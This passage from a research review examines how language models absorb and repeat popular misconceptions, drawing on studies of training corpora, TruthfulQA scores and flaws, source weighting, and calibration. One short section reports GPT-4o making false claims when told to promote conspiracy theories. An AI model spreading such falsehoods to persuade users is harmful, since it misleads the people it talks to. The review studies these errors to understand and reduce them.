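Random errors had a weaker effect. When each problem came with one right solution and four different wrong ones, the right solution made up 20% of the text, but models with 86 million parameters assigned it 36% of the probability. However, Krestnikov trained only two models for that test.

The results suggest that a model can learn a set of answers more easily when they follow a rule, whether or not the rule is true. Right answers in mathematics follow rules by definition, but many facts, such as birthdays, don't, so the true answers may be no easier to learn than false ones. Scattered errors would then help the true answer only because each wrong answer would appear less often.

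In an early version of the paper, Krestnikov went further and proposed that training favours whichever set of answers is easiest to compress, so a more complicated false system should lose more probability to the truth. Krestnikov withdrew this claim in the current version. Going from one false rule to two barely changed the right answer's share of the probability, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The claim had appeared strongly supported because the right answer's success in pairs rose from 47% to 79%. A second test, with false rules that required the model to remember more and more numbers, failed in the same way. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that coherent errors do better than the truth at equal frequency and that the advantage over random errors exists at every model size.

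Two further results don't fit a simple division between scattered and coherent errors. A false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each problem lost to the truth, which had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. In another experiment, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten wrong answers appeared. Models could partly learn this pattern, and the right answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. But the right answer was still more probable than the specific wrong answer set by the digit, so the models may have become less sure of the arithmetic instead of moving towards the error.

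The models are tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. The runs above a billion parameters used two models per condition and covered less than half of the training text. The advantage over random errors may also depend on the model's design, since an older design with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2%.

Tests on ordinary prose give limited support. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so "France" always became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text rated the true paragraph higher in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out the substitution.

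A copied forum answer also differs from these false rules because it repeats one claim about one question, while a false rule produces new wrong answers to many questions. Each wrong solution appeared only once in the main corpus, so that experiment doesn't measure the effect of repeating one error a thousand times. The training experiments with false capitals are closer to that case, and there too false answers became more common as the share of false statements rose.

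### Truthful groups of writers

A model responds to the whole prompt, so it may follow the majority among documents that resemble the prompt rather than the majority overall. In the worked example, suppose the 60 wrong documents all give the same answer, and that only 10 of them are formal, compared with 30 of the 40 correct ones. The correct answer then leads by 30 to 10 among formal documents, while the wrong one leads by 50 to 10 among informal documents. A model that has learned this pattern could give the correct answer a probability of 75% when the prompt reads like a formal document and 17% when it reads like a casual post.

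Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model could group writers who tend to be accurate into a truthful *persona*, because such writers may share features across topics, such as their vocabulary or the facts they agree on. The model could infer from a prompt whether that persona is likely to be writing, and continue accordingly. It could then side with a truthful minority even on a subject where it has seen few accurate writers.

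They first tested the idea on Alpaca, an early assistant based on LLaMA, using questions that people often answer with a misconception. A simple classifier used the model's internal state, taken after it had processed a question but before it answered, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its accuracy was at most about 70%. Always guessing "untruthful" would have been right about 60% of the time, so the result only weakly supports the idea.

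Further training provides stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that called for different facts. Its truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers instead lowered the rate to 10% or less. Training on ordinary trivia didn't improve it, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. A fifth of the training questions produced nearly the full effect, which suggests that the training brought out something the model had already learned.

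However, Alpaca may also have learned a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer because many of the questions presuppose something false. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training lowered it to 31%, which is less likely to be due to chance.

Researchers trained small models on artificial arithmetic to find out what kind of corpus produces a persona. Each equation was labeled with its writer's name, and each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one corpus, some writers were nearly always right about every operator and others were nearly always wrong. When given equations from a new writer who was right about three operators, the model correctly completed that writer's equations for a fourth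 operator.

In another corpus, every writer was right about some operators and wrong about others. This corpus also included the correct meaning of each operator, but it had no group of writers who were consistently truthful. When the same new writer used the fourth operator, the model tended to give the false answer, because the most similar writer in the training data was wrong about that operator. If this carries over to the web, a persona helps only when the same kinds of writer are accurate across many subjects, so a forum whose members are right about cooking but wrong about medicine would be a poor guide for a model.

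The small models seemed to hold both answers. Joshi and colleagues could recover the true answer from a model's internal state at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of writer the equation named. This may be why a little post-training can change what a model says, since it may only have to change which of two learned answers the model gives. But the artificial equations named their writers, while a real model has to infer the writer from the text, and the experiments don't identify the features it would use.

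### Formal style and learned trust

Formality is one such feature. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, created two contradictory biographies for each of 1,000 invented people, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. They wrote the two versions in different styles, with five texts for each, and further trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on all of them. Since both versions were equally common, a model that followed frequency alone would favour each half the time.

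The model favoured the newspaper version over the social media version for 61% of the facts, and over a version written like a novel for 64%. It favoured correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones for 60%. It didn't distinguish between newspaper and scientific styles. The effect depended heavily on the kind of fact. The model favoured newspaper style over social media style for 78% of birth dates but only 53% of employers. The results were similar when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model was not just matching the style of the test sentences.

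Li and colleagues explain this as trust that a model learns from agreement. If newspapers usually agree with the rest of a corpus and novels usually don't, a model can learn to give newspapers more weight. They tested the explanation with two groups of invented newspapers. Neutral texts about some people supported the first group's version of the facts nine times for every time they supported the second's. For other people, the model saw only one text from each group, and it favoured the first group there too.

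They could also undo the model's existing preference for newspaper-style texts over novel-style texts. The preference disappeared when both styles had equal support and reversed when the novels had nine times as much.

A model's learned trust in a reliable source could therefore outweigh a local majority. A medical encyclopedia that agrees with other documents on thousands of ordinary facts might have more influence on a disputed one. But the model learns which sources to trust only from their agreement with other documents. In a field where most documents are wrong, it would trust sources that repeat common errors over those that correct them. This last point is an inference, because Li and colleagues used invented facts with no true answer.

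They also did not measure how many informal documents it takes to outweigh one formal document. With equal numbers of each, the preferences were mostly around 60%, too weak to suggest that style alone would outweigh thousands of copies. The experiment also added texts to a finished model instead of training one from the start.

### When the sources are in the prompt

An assistant with web search faces a similar conflict when the pages it finds disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two contradictory tables about an invented person, product or place, attributed each table to a made-up source, and asked which fact was right. They used 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders, and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

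Most models gave the most weight to government agencies, then to newspapers, and the least to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers also carried more weight.

Repetition reversed these preferences. Schuster and colleagues let one government source compete with social media users in three ways:

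| Support for the social media version | Average change from the case without repetition |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30 points |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media version. In the third, the models stayed with the government source. Adding a second copy of the same source had a much larger effect than adding a different source, although a different source should matter more. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

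This experiment tests how trained models use information in a prompt, so it doesn't show how they weigh sources during pretraining. It does apply to search, where several copied threads could outweigh a more reliable page. The models also had to choose from fixed options without first reasoning in writing, so an assistant that compares its sources step by step might do better.

### A false story without its number

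Copies of a rumour can agree on one detail and differ on another. Tian and Rizoiu varied two details of the bushfire story separately, writing passages that gave the number of people as either 24 or 183 and described them either as facing charges over fires allegedly lit on purpose or as "arrested for arson". Only the version with 24 people facing charges matched the police report.

Whether models repeated the false story depended far more on the wording of the passages than on the number they gave. The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 58% of answers from models trained on the arrest wording with the correct number, and in 67% with the inflated one. It never appeared in answers from models trained on the charges wording, even when they had learned the figure of 183. Checking for that figure would therefore miss models that had learned the false story with the correct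 number.

A model can also stop repeating an exact false figure but still be influenced by it. Models trained on the original Facebook posts initially answered "183" to 22 of 48 questions about the number of people charged. Later in training they did so only 3 times, often giving 133 instead. Tian and Rizoiu also compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, both well above the true count of 24. By this measure, wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Some of that rise was general drift, because models trained on neutral text also got worse, from 55 to 68, but the models trained on false posts ended with the most errors.

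Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with false capitals show that an error can also persist after a model has learned to favour the right answer. They trained some models on false capitals and then on the correct ones. Afterwards, the models favoured the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. The models were also tested in a guessing game, where a fixed program was given eight cities and asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. The program then chose the city that best fitted the replies. It found the right capital in only 10.8% of games, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing, compared with 88.4% for models that had the same corrective training but no earlier false training.

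The models' yes-or-no answers had become nearly random, and most of the failed games did not end with the false capital. The models had therefore lost usable knowledge more than they had acquired a hidden belief in the false answer. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they would in a real corpus, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Each experiment had only three training runs, too few to show how general this is, but the contrast suggests that keeping true statements in the corpus protects a model even when false ones are present.

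### Can a denial teach the myth?

A page that debunks a myth usually repeats it. The sentence "It is a myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" contains the false claim word for word, so pretraining on it raises the probability of "visible" after "the Great Wall is", just as pretraining on a page that asserts the claim would. A model that makes full use of the opening words, "It is a myth that", can learn when the claim appears as a myth, but one that relies mainly on the nearest words could learn the association without the denial.

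The wording of the prompt could then affect whether the model repeats the myth or corrects it, as it may have done with the disputed medical claims. The question "Is the Great Wall really visible from the Moon?" resembles the headings of debunking pages, while a request for a poem about astronauts admiring the wall does not.

A correction can also avoid repeating the myth by saying that astronauts on the Moon could not make out the wall. This links the wall with being invisible and gives the model no false statement to learn. Joshi and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the labels on fact-checking pages could help a model work out which kinds of writers are unreliable.

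In the bushfire experiment, models trained on corrected posts asserted arson arrests in only two more answers than models trained on neutral text. That difference is too small to show that the corrections taught the myth. We also can't tell from this comparison whether repeating the myth to deny it is worse than just giving the correct account.

The corrections were less successful with the details. Models trained on the corrected posts gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, compared with 17 for models trained on the false posts and only 2 after neutral training. The models learned from the corrected posts to describe charges instead of arrests, but one of the figures they gave was 14 instead of 24.

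## Do current models still repeat popular misconceptions?

The experiments with false capitals and contradictory arithmetic used small models and invented text. Researchers can also look for inherited errors by asking ordinary models questions that many people get wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known set of such questions, with 817 in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis.

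### What the 2021 test found

Lin and colleagues had models answer using greedy decoding and did the judging themselves. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. The best model, the largest version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions. The one human participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and about two minutes for each, was truthful on 94%. When answers also had to be informative, the scores fell to 21% for GPT-3 and 87% for the participant.

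Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues took this trend as a sign that models had inherited human errors. A model can be wrong because it hasn't learned its training text well enough, as when GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812. Such mistakes should become rarer as models grow. But if the training text makes a false answer probable, a larger model should give that answer more often, because larger models match the text more closely. Lin and colleagues call these answers *imitative falsehoods*.

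The questions might also have been hard for some other reason. The researchers picked 437 of them because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, and wrote the other 380 after seeing what fooled it. They therefore ran three checks. In the GPT-Neo/J family, which played no part in choosing the questions, larger models also did worse. Rewording the questions changed the scores little. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

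Part of the small models' advantage came from giving less informative answers than larger models. That can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse when choosing between fixed answers. All of these results are consistent with models inheriting false claims from their training text, but Lin and colleagues did not count how often those claims appeared in it.

### Scores since then

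By January 2025 the trend had reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reported that the most capable models tended to score highest and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Larger base models also seemed to do better than smaller ones, although the researchers were unsure whether this held for written answers.

They don't explain why the trend reversed in base models. Perhaps the models of 2021 were large enough to learn the superstition about mirrors but too small to learn which kinds of writer believe it. This would fit Joshi and colleagues' idea of a truthful persona, but it is conjecture.

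The table shows some later scores. The 2024 figures come from *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). The JT-Safe score comes from *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026), and the other 2026 scores come from *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)* (2026), a listing by the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand.

| Model | Year of score | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
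| Phi-3-mini | 2024 | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 62.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 2024 | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2026 | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2026 | 79.9% |
| JT-Safe-V2-35B | 2026 | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2026 | 81.9% |

None of these is a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Researchers run the test in several formats, so the scores can't be compared closely with one another or with GPT-3's 58%. In May 2026, two models in the table had scores above 81%, while the top score on another public leaderboard was 66.9%.

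A model's score can depend entirely on the format of its answers. In *TriEval* (2026), a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku scored zero because it wrote explanations and the scoring program accepted only a single letter.

### Faults in the benchmark

Some reference answers are wrong or out of date. One common scoring method compares the probabilities a model gives to several ready-made answers and treats the most probable as the model's choice. A model can therefore lose a point because it prefers the style of a false answer, even if it would have written a true one. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of Llama 3.1 405B that this method had marked as wrong, and judged that more than 200 of them, about a quarter of the test, could have been correct.

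According to one reference answer, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, but Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the test came out. Another question asks who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", and the reference answer is that nobody knows. Llama replied that people often attribute the line to Freud but that there is no solid evidence he said it, and this answer was marked wrong.

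These faults lower scores, but others raise them. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, and Bang and colleagues say the test is saturated because developers' training data now include it. A model that has memorised the reference answer about knuckles can answer that question correctly, but its score is no longer good evidence about misconceptions that aren't on the test.

The wording of the options can also give answers away. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options often meant the same thing. If two options both say, in different words, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, neither can be the only right answer. Evans and colleagues therefore made a new version with one true and one false answer to each question. Nearly all models scored higher on it, which the researchers took as a sign that the extra options had not been helping. This is weak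 evidence, because random guessing also scores higher with two options. Models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated, which is better evidence that few had exploited the flaw.

The new version has a flaw of its own. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of the answers:

- the number of negative words
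- whether the answer starts with one
- the proportion of hedging words
- the number of words
- their average length
- the variety of the vocabulary

The classifier picked out correct answers 68.9% of the time without access to the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. The count of negative words was the most useful feature, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a study in which a small language model reached 83% accuracy after being trained to choose between the answers without the questions.

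Negative words are common in the true answers because, as Joshi and colleagues noted, the right answer is often "no". To test how much harm the cue could do, Namjoo and colleagues used 131 new questions on which it favored the false answer. The false answers were long, hedged and negative, and the true ones were plain statements. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the full set of TruthfulQA answers chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time. After training on 476 pairs with most of the cue removed, it chose the true answer 45.0% of the time. On naturally worded questions, the choice of training set made no clear difference.

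This shows that training a classifier on TruthfulQA may teach it to recognise negative sentences, but not that assistants get their scores that way. The cleaned set ranked 14 open models in much the same order as the full one (rank correlation 0.915). Models also can't use the cue to choose between options when they have to write their own answers, as in the original 2021 test. So the improvement since 2021 is probably real for the myths on the list, but its size is uncertain.

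### What explains the improvement?

Post-training probably accounts for much of it. Evans and colleagues found that assistants scored well above base models of similar general ability. But not all post-training has this effect. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that training on human preferences lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 25% on average. Most of the loss came from the first stage, in which the models learned to imitate example answers. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a small OLMo 2 model scored 42.1% before preference training and between 41.6% and 44.9% after it, depending on which of eight sets of preferences was used.

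The outcome seems to depend on whether the training rewards truth. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) compares several methods on Qwen2.5-14B, which began at 50.0%:

| Training | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Imitating example answers | 37.1% |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 47.2% |
| Preference pairs that take factual errors into account | 58.5% |

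Ordinary preference training teaches a model what raters like, and raters may share the misconception. The last method also uses labels that show which answers contain factual errors. Companies that build the leading assistants may do something similar, but outsiders can't check.

A short instruction can also make a model more accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o discussed conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. When it was told to argue for the theory, 22.8% of its checkable claims were false, as judged by another AI model with web access. When it was also told to use accurate arguments, the share fell to 5.9%, so GPT-4o could evidently recognise many of the falsehoods it had been using. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. For well-known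 conspiracy theories, a model may therefore be able to produce both the false story and its refutation, and training and instructions affect which one people see.

Asking models to reason step by step before answering has had mixed results. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 12 points on 200 TruthfulQA questions, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.5% with reasoning and 76.1% without it.

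Reasoning can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary trivia. Turning on the model's reasoning mode changed its answers from wrong to right on 12.3% of the questions and from right to wrong on 5.4%. Accuracy rose from 24.7% to 31.6%, but the model missed more than a fifth of the questions it had originally answered correctly. These were small models, and trivia questions rarely have a popular wrong answer. Reasoning should help most when a model has also learned facts that contradict a myth, such as the width of the Great Wall and the distance to the Moon for the myth that the wall is visible from there.

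Web search gives a model access to corrections it may not have learned. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 answered 55.8% of factual questions correctly from memory and 77.7% of a different set when it could search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. Because the questions differed, the gaps don't measure how much search helped.

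Search can also introduce errors, as the glue recipe showed. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5 deceptive evidence for false claims and had it rate how strongly it believed them, with higher ratings meaning stronger belief. Its average ratings rose from 1.2–1.9 to 2.9–3.9, depending on the difficulty of the claims. A model that rejects a myth from memory may therefore accept it after reading a persuasive page.

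### Myths about autism

TruthfulQA consists mostly of misconceptions that are widely known to be false. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, tested a narrower subject by giving 28 statements about autism, 18 myths and 10 facts, to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini and to 178 people in Spain. The tests took place in May 2025, and the paper doesn't give exact model versions. Nearly nine in ten participants had a university education, and about one in five had a close relationship with an autistic person.

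The models' average error rate was 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for the participants. GPT-4 had the lowest rate among the models (41.6%), followed by Claude (44.1%) and Gemini (48.7%). The models did better than the participants on myths that medical writers have widely debunked, such as the claims that screen use causes autism and that autism is a mental illness. They did worse on claims about autistic people's social and emotional lives, such as that they have no empathy or that their repetitive behaviours serve no purpose.

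The study's method is too weak to establish this pattern, which is what one would expect if models had learned corrections only for the famous myths. The researchers scored people and models differently. They counted a person who chose the neutral option for a myth as not believing it, which added nothing to the human error rate. They scored models by percentage of agreement, so a model that gave every statement 50% would have an error rate of 50%. The reported 44.8% could therefore come largely from cautious answers. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel observe that Claude tended to avoid blunt statements.

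The human figures are also inconsistent. In the paper's tables, an average of 22% of participants agreed with each myth and 28% failed to agree with each fact. The overall error rate should therefore be about 24%, well below the reported 36.2%. The lower figure would make the models look even worse by comparison, but the discrepancy casts doubt on the analysis. The paper has no table of the models' results for each statement, so readers can't check which myths the models accepted.

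Some of the statements are also ambiguous. "They do not adapt to changes" is false as a claim about all autistic people, but difficulty with change is one of the signs doctors use to diagnose autism. A model's partial agreement may therefore reflect a medical description instead of a popular myth.

### Errors in code

Programming is the closest test of what models learn from forums, because researchers already know which Stack Overflow answers are insecure and how many near-copies exist. They could describe the certificate error to a model and see whether it suggests the code that accepts every certificate.

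A high rate of insecure answers would not prove that a model learned the error from the forum. Accepting every certificate is the quickest way to make the error message disappear, so a model could arrive at it without having seen the forum code. Post-training might even encourage this if, like the programmers who upvoted the fix, it rewards working code without checking whether it is safe. It would be better evidence if the model's code contained arbitrary details that the forum copies share, such as an odd variable name or an unnecessary line, because copying from the forum would then be the most likely explanation.

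Outdated code can also be used to test whether a model favors the most frequent answer. When developers replace a command in a software library, they usually announce the date. Suppose a corpus contains ten years of answers that use the old command and two years that use the new one. If answers appeared at a steady rate, the old command would appear five times as often, even though every answer was right when it was written. A model that still recommended the old command would show a frequency effect, but its answer would not be a cascade error, because the people who wrote the early answers could all have read the manual rather than copied each other.

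Lin and colleagues liken imitative falsehoods to the buggy code that GPT-3 models learned to write from GitHub. The models picked up these errors from shared code, but GitHub is a site where programmers publish their projects, not a forum where people vote on answers.

More recent figures cover a different coding error, in which models recommend software packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of software that programmers install by name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name that models sometimes recommend. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports on five models, with about 40,000 answers from each. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, had a rate of 3.6%.

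An invented package is usually a guess, like the made-up birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' work, so these rates don't measure how often models copy insecure code. They do show that one kind of error can persist while another declines. The lowest rate of invented packages barely changed between 2024 and 2026, while scores on TruthfulQA appear to have risen. The comparison of package rates is rough because GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's leading model, while some of the newer models are small, cheap versions.

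### Have models unlearned only the famous myths?

There are good reasons to suspect that current models still repeat popular misconceptions. A misconception known mainly to nurses or electricians may attract little debunking and be missing from the public tests that developers use to check their models. Jia and colleagues' results fit this suspicion, since none of the three assistants with public corpora denied the claims about magnets and fluoride. The autism study also supports it, though perhaps only weakly.

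In Joshi and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca, training on truthful answers helped much less on a separate set of misconceptions, which also suggests that corrections may not generalize well.

*TriEval* seems to offer contrary evidence. The three open models it tested answered 12, 19 and 25 of the 30 questions correctly, and the questions they missed most often were about widespread cultural myths. The paper attributes this to repetition in the training data, but gives no counts to support this. At least two of the three were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they may not have learned the corrections as well as larger models have.

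A better test would start from an open corpus. Researchers would choose false claims that differ in how many documents assert and how many debunk them, and write new questions about each claim so that no model could have memorised the answers. They would ask both direct questions and ones that take the claim for granted, since assistants endorsed false medical claims more often when the question presupposed them. They would also include true claims, so that a model could not succeed by always answering "no".

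Testing a base model and the assistant built from it would help separate the possible causes. If debunking pages corrected the famous myths, the base model should already reject them more often than obscure ones. If developers corrected them in post-training, the assistant should improve on its base model mainly for famous myths. Similar gains on famous and obscure myths would suggest that post-training made the model more truthful in general.

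The test would need about 200 famous myths and 200 obscure ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% on the famous myths and 20% on the obscure ones. The medical study had only 12 claims, and the autism study had 18 myths.

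## Are the repeated errors stated with confidence?

Tests such as TruthfulQA count wrong answers, but a wrong answer does less harm if the reader can see that the model's confidence is low. Someone who reads that the Great Wall is "possibly" visible from the Moon may look it up. Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways, which often give different results.

### Three kinds of confidence

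*Token probability* is the probability a model gives to the words of its answer. *Agreement across samples* is the share of repeated attempts that produce the same answer when the program picks tokens with some randomness. *Stated certainty* is what the model writes about its own confidence, such as "probably" or "90% sure".

A model's samples can agree much more often than its underlying probabilities suggest. At a temperature of 0.5, the imaginary model that gives "visible" a probability of 70% would write it in 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84% of samples. The certainty a model states may match neither the agreement nor the probability, because the model predicts "I'm certain" like any other text, from the way people write and from the examples in its post-training.

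Token probability can also understate a model's confidence, because the model may split its probability between phrasings that mean the same thing, such as "visible" and "can be seen". To avoid this, some researchers sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and measure how widely the probability is spread over the groups. This measure, *semantic entropy*, is low when nearly all the answers mean the same thing.

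### Confidence about what people write

Pretraining tends to make a model well calibrated, but only as a predictor of its training text. Kalai and colleagues explain that if a model consistently gave its likelier continuations too little probability, scaling those probabilities up slightly and the rest down would reduce the training loss. Any model flexible enough to make that adjustment should have made it by the end of pretraining.

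Their proof assumes training text without errors, so a model that matches the text also matches the truth. When the text repeats a popular falsehood, a model can match the text and still be wrong. If people complete a sentence about the Great Wall with "visible" 90% of the time, a model that gives "visible" a 90% probability is perfectly calibrated to the text. It would give the same 90% if the wall were visible, or if nearly all the documents were copies.

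Calibration is also an average over many questions. If a model answers 1,000 exam questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, it is calibrated about the truth as well. But its 100 errors could include every question that involves a popular misconception, and it would then be 90% confident and wrong on all of them. Good calibration on general knowledge is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on popular misconceptions.

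### What post-training and test scores change

In OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the model's probabilities for the options closely matched how often those options were right before reinforcement learning, but the match was clearly worse afterwards. Smaller open models show a similar change. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) examines errors on questions that a model could also answer correctly. About 20% of these errors had a probability of 0.5 or more in the base version of Mistral 7B, and 0.9 or more in the assistant version. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

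A model can become more accurate as its calibration gets worse. Reinforcement learning pushes the model to put nearly all its probability on one high-scoring answer. If the rewards favour saying the Great Wall is invisible from space, that answer might go from 30% to 99%. The model then predicts web text less well but answers correctly. If the people rating the answers believe the myth that the wall is visible, the same process makes the model more confident in the myth.

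Kalai and colleagues blame part of the overconfidence on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at best.

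They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for each mistake. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

points, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

This would discourage a model from making up a birthday, but it would do less about a popular falsehood. A model that assigns a myth a 95% probability would still answer at the 90% threshold, because its expected score under that probability is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. Since the myth is false, it would lose nine points. Developers who trained on such scores would have a strong reason to correct that myth, but the model would repeat the next one just as readily. The case against current scoring also rests on a proof and a survey of benchmarks, neither of which measures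 how much overconfidence the scoring causes. Measuring that would require training the same model under both rules.

### Errors made with high certainty

Simhi and colleagues tested whether models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they are able to give the right one. They asked each question six times and kept those that the model got right every time. Then they asked again with a different introduction, for example one in the voice of a child doing a school project. They measured how certain the model was of the answers it now got wrong, using token probability, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. They counted an error as highly certain if its certainty passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

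*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, used more natural prompts, such as ordinary requests for help. With these prompts, three base models gave wrong answers to 4% to 11% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. Base and assistant models made 9% to 43% of such errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The base models therefore made highly certain errors on at most about 5% of the questions they could answer. The same highly certain errors tended to recur when the researchers changed the prompt, so they were not random.

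Most of these errors are not popular falsehoods, because the studies are designed to filter those out. A model that has learned a myth gives it every time, so it fails the first step and the studies drop the question. The first paper leaves errors of that kind to future work. The errors also differed from model to model, whereas a falsehood common across the web should mislead many models at once. For pairs of models that could both answer a question, the overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same questions.

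The examples suggest another cause, which is that the models gave the name most closely associated with the subject. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, one assistant answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99. When asked who wrote a song, a base model gave the name of its singer, Miley Cyrus. A few of the answers marked wrong may be correct. One question asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, and the researchers marked "species richness" as wrong because the reference answer was "biodiversity".

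### Asking the same model again

A user who doubts an answer can ask again, but a model that has learned a popular falsehood will probably repeat it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors by taking a model's greedy answer to each trivia or science question, drawing 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and identifying the wrong answers that had the same meaning all 16 times. A model can be this consistent without being nearly certain. If there are only two possible answers, a wrong one with a probability of 82% at a temperature of 1 will appear in all 15 samples about half the time.

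Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but the errors they repeated in every sample stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting errors. Each score in the table is the chance that a method rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text.

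| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails partly because the researchers chose these errors for showing no variation. The drop in the other rows is more informative, since the researchers did not select the errors by probability or activations.

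Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data may cause some repeated errors, but they did not test this. Their figures suggest that misconceptions aren't the main cause. When a 14-billion-parameter model repeated an error every time, a 70-billion-parameter model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. However, the larger model may have learned some of the corrections, so this doesn't rule misconceptions out.

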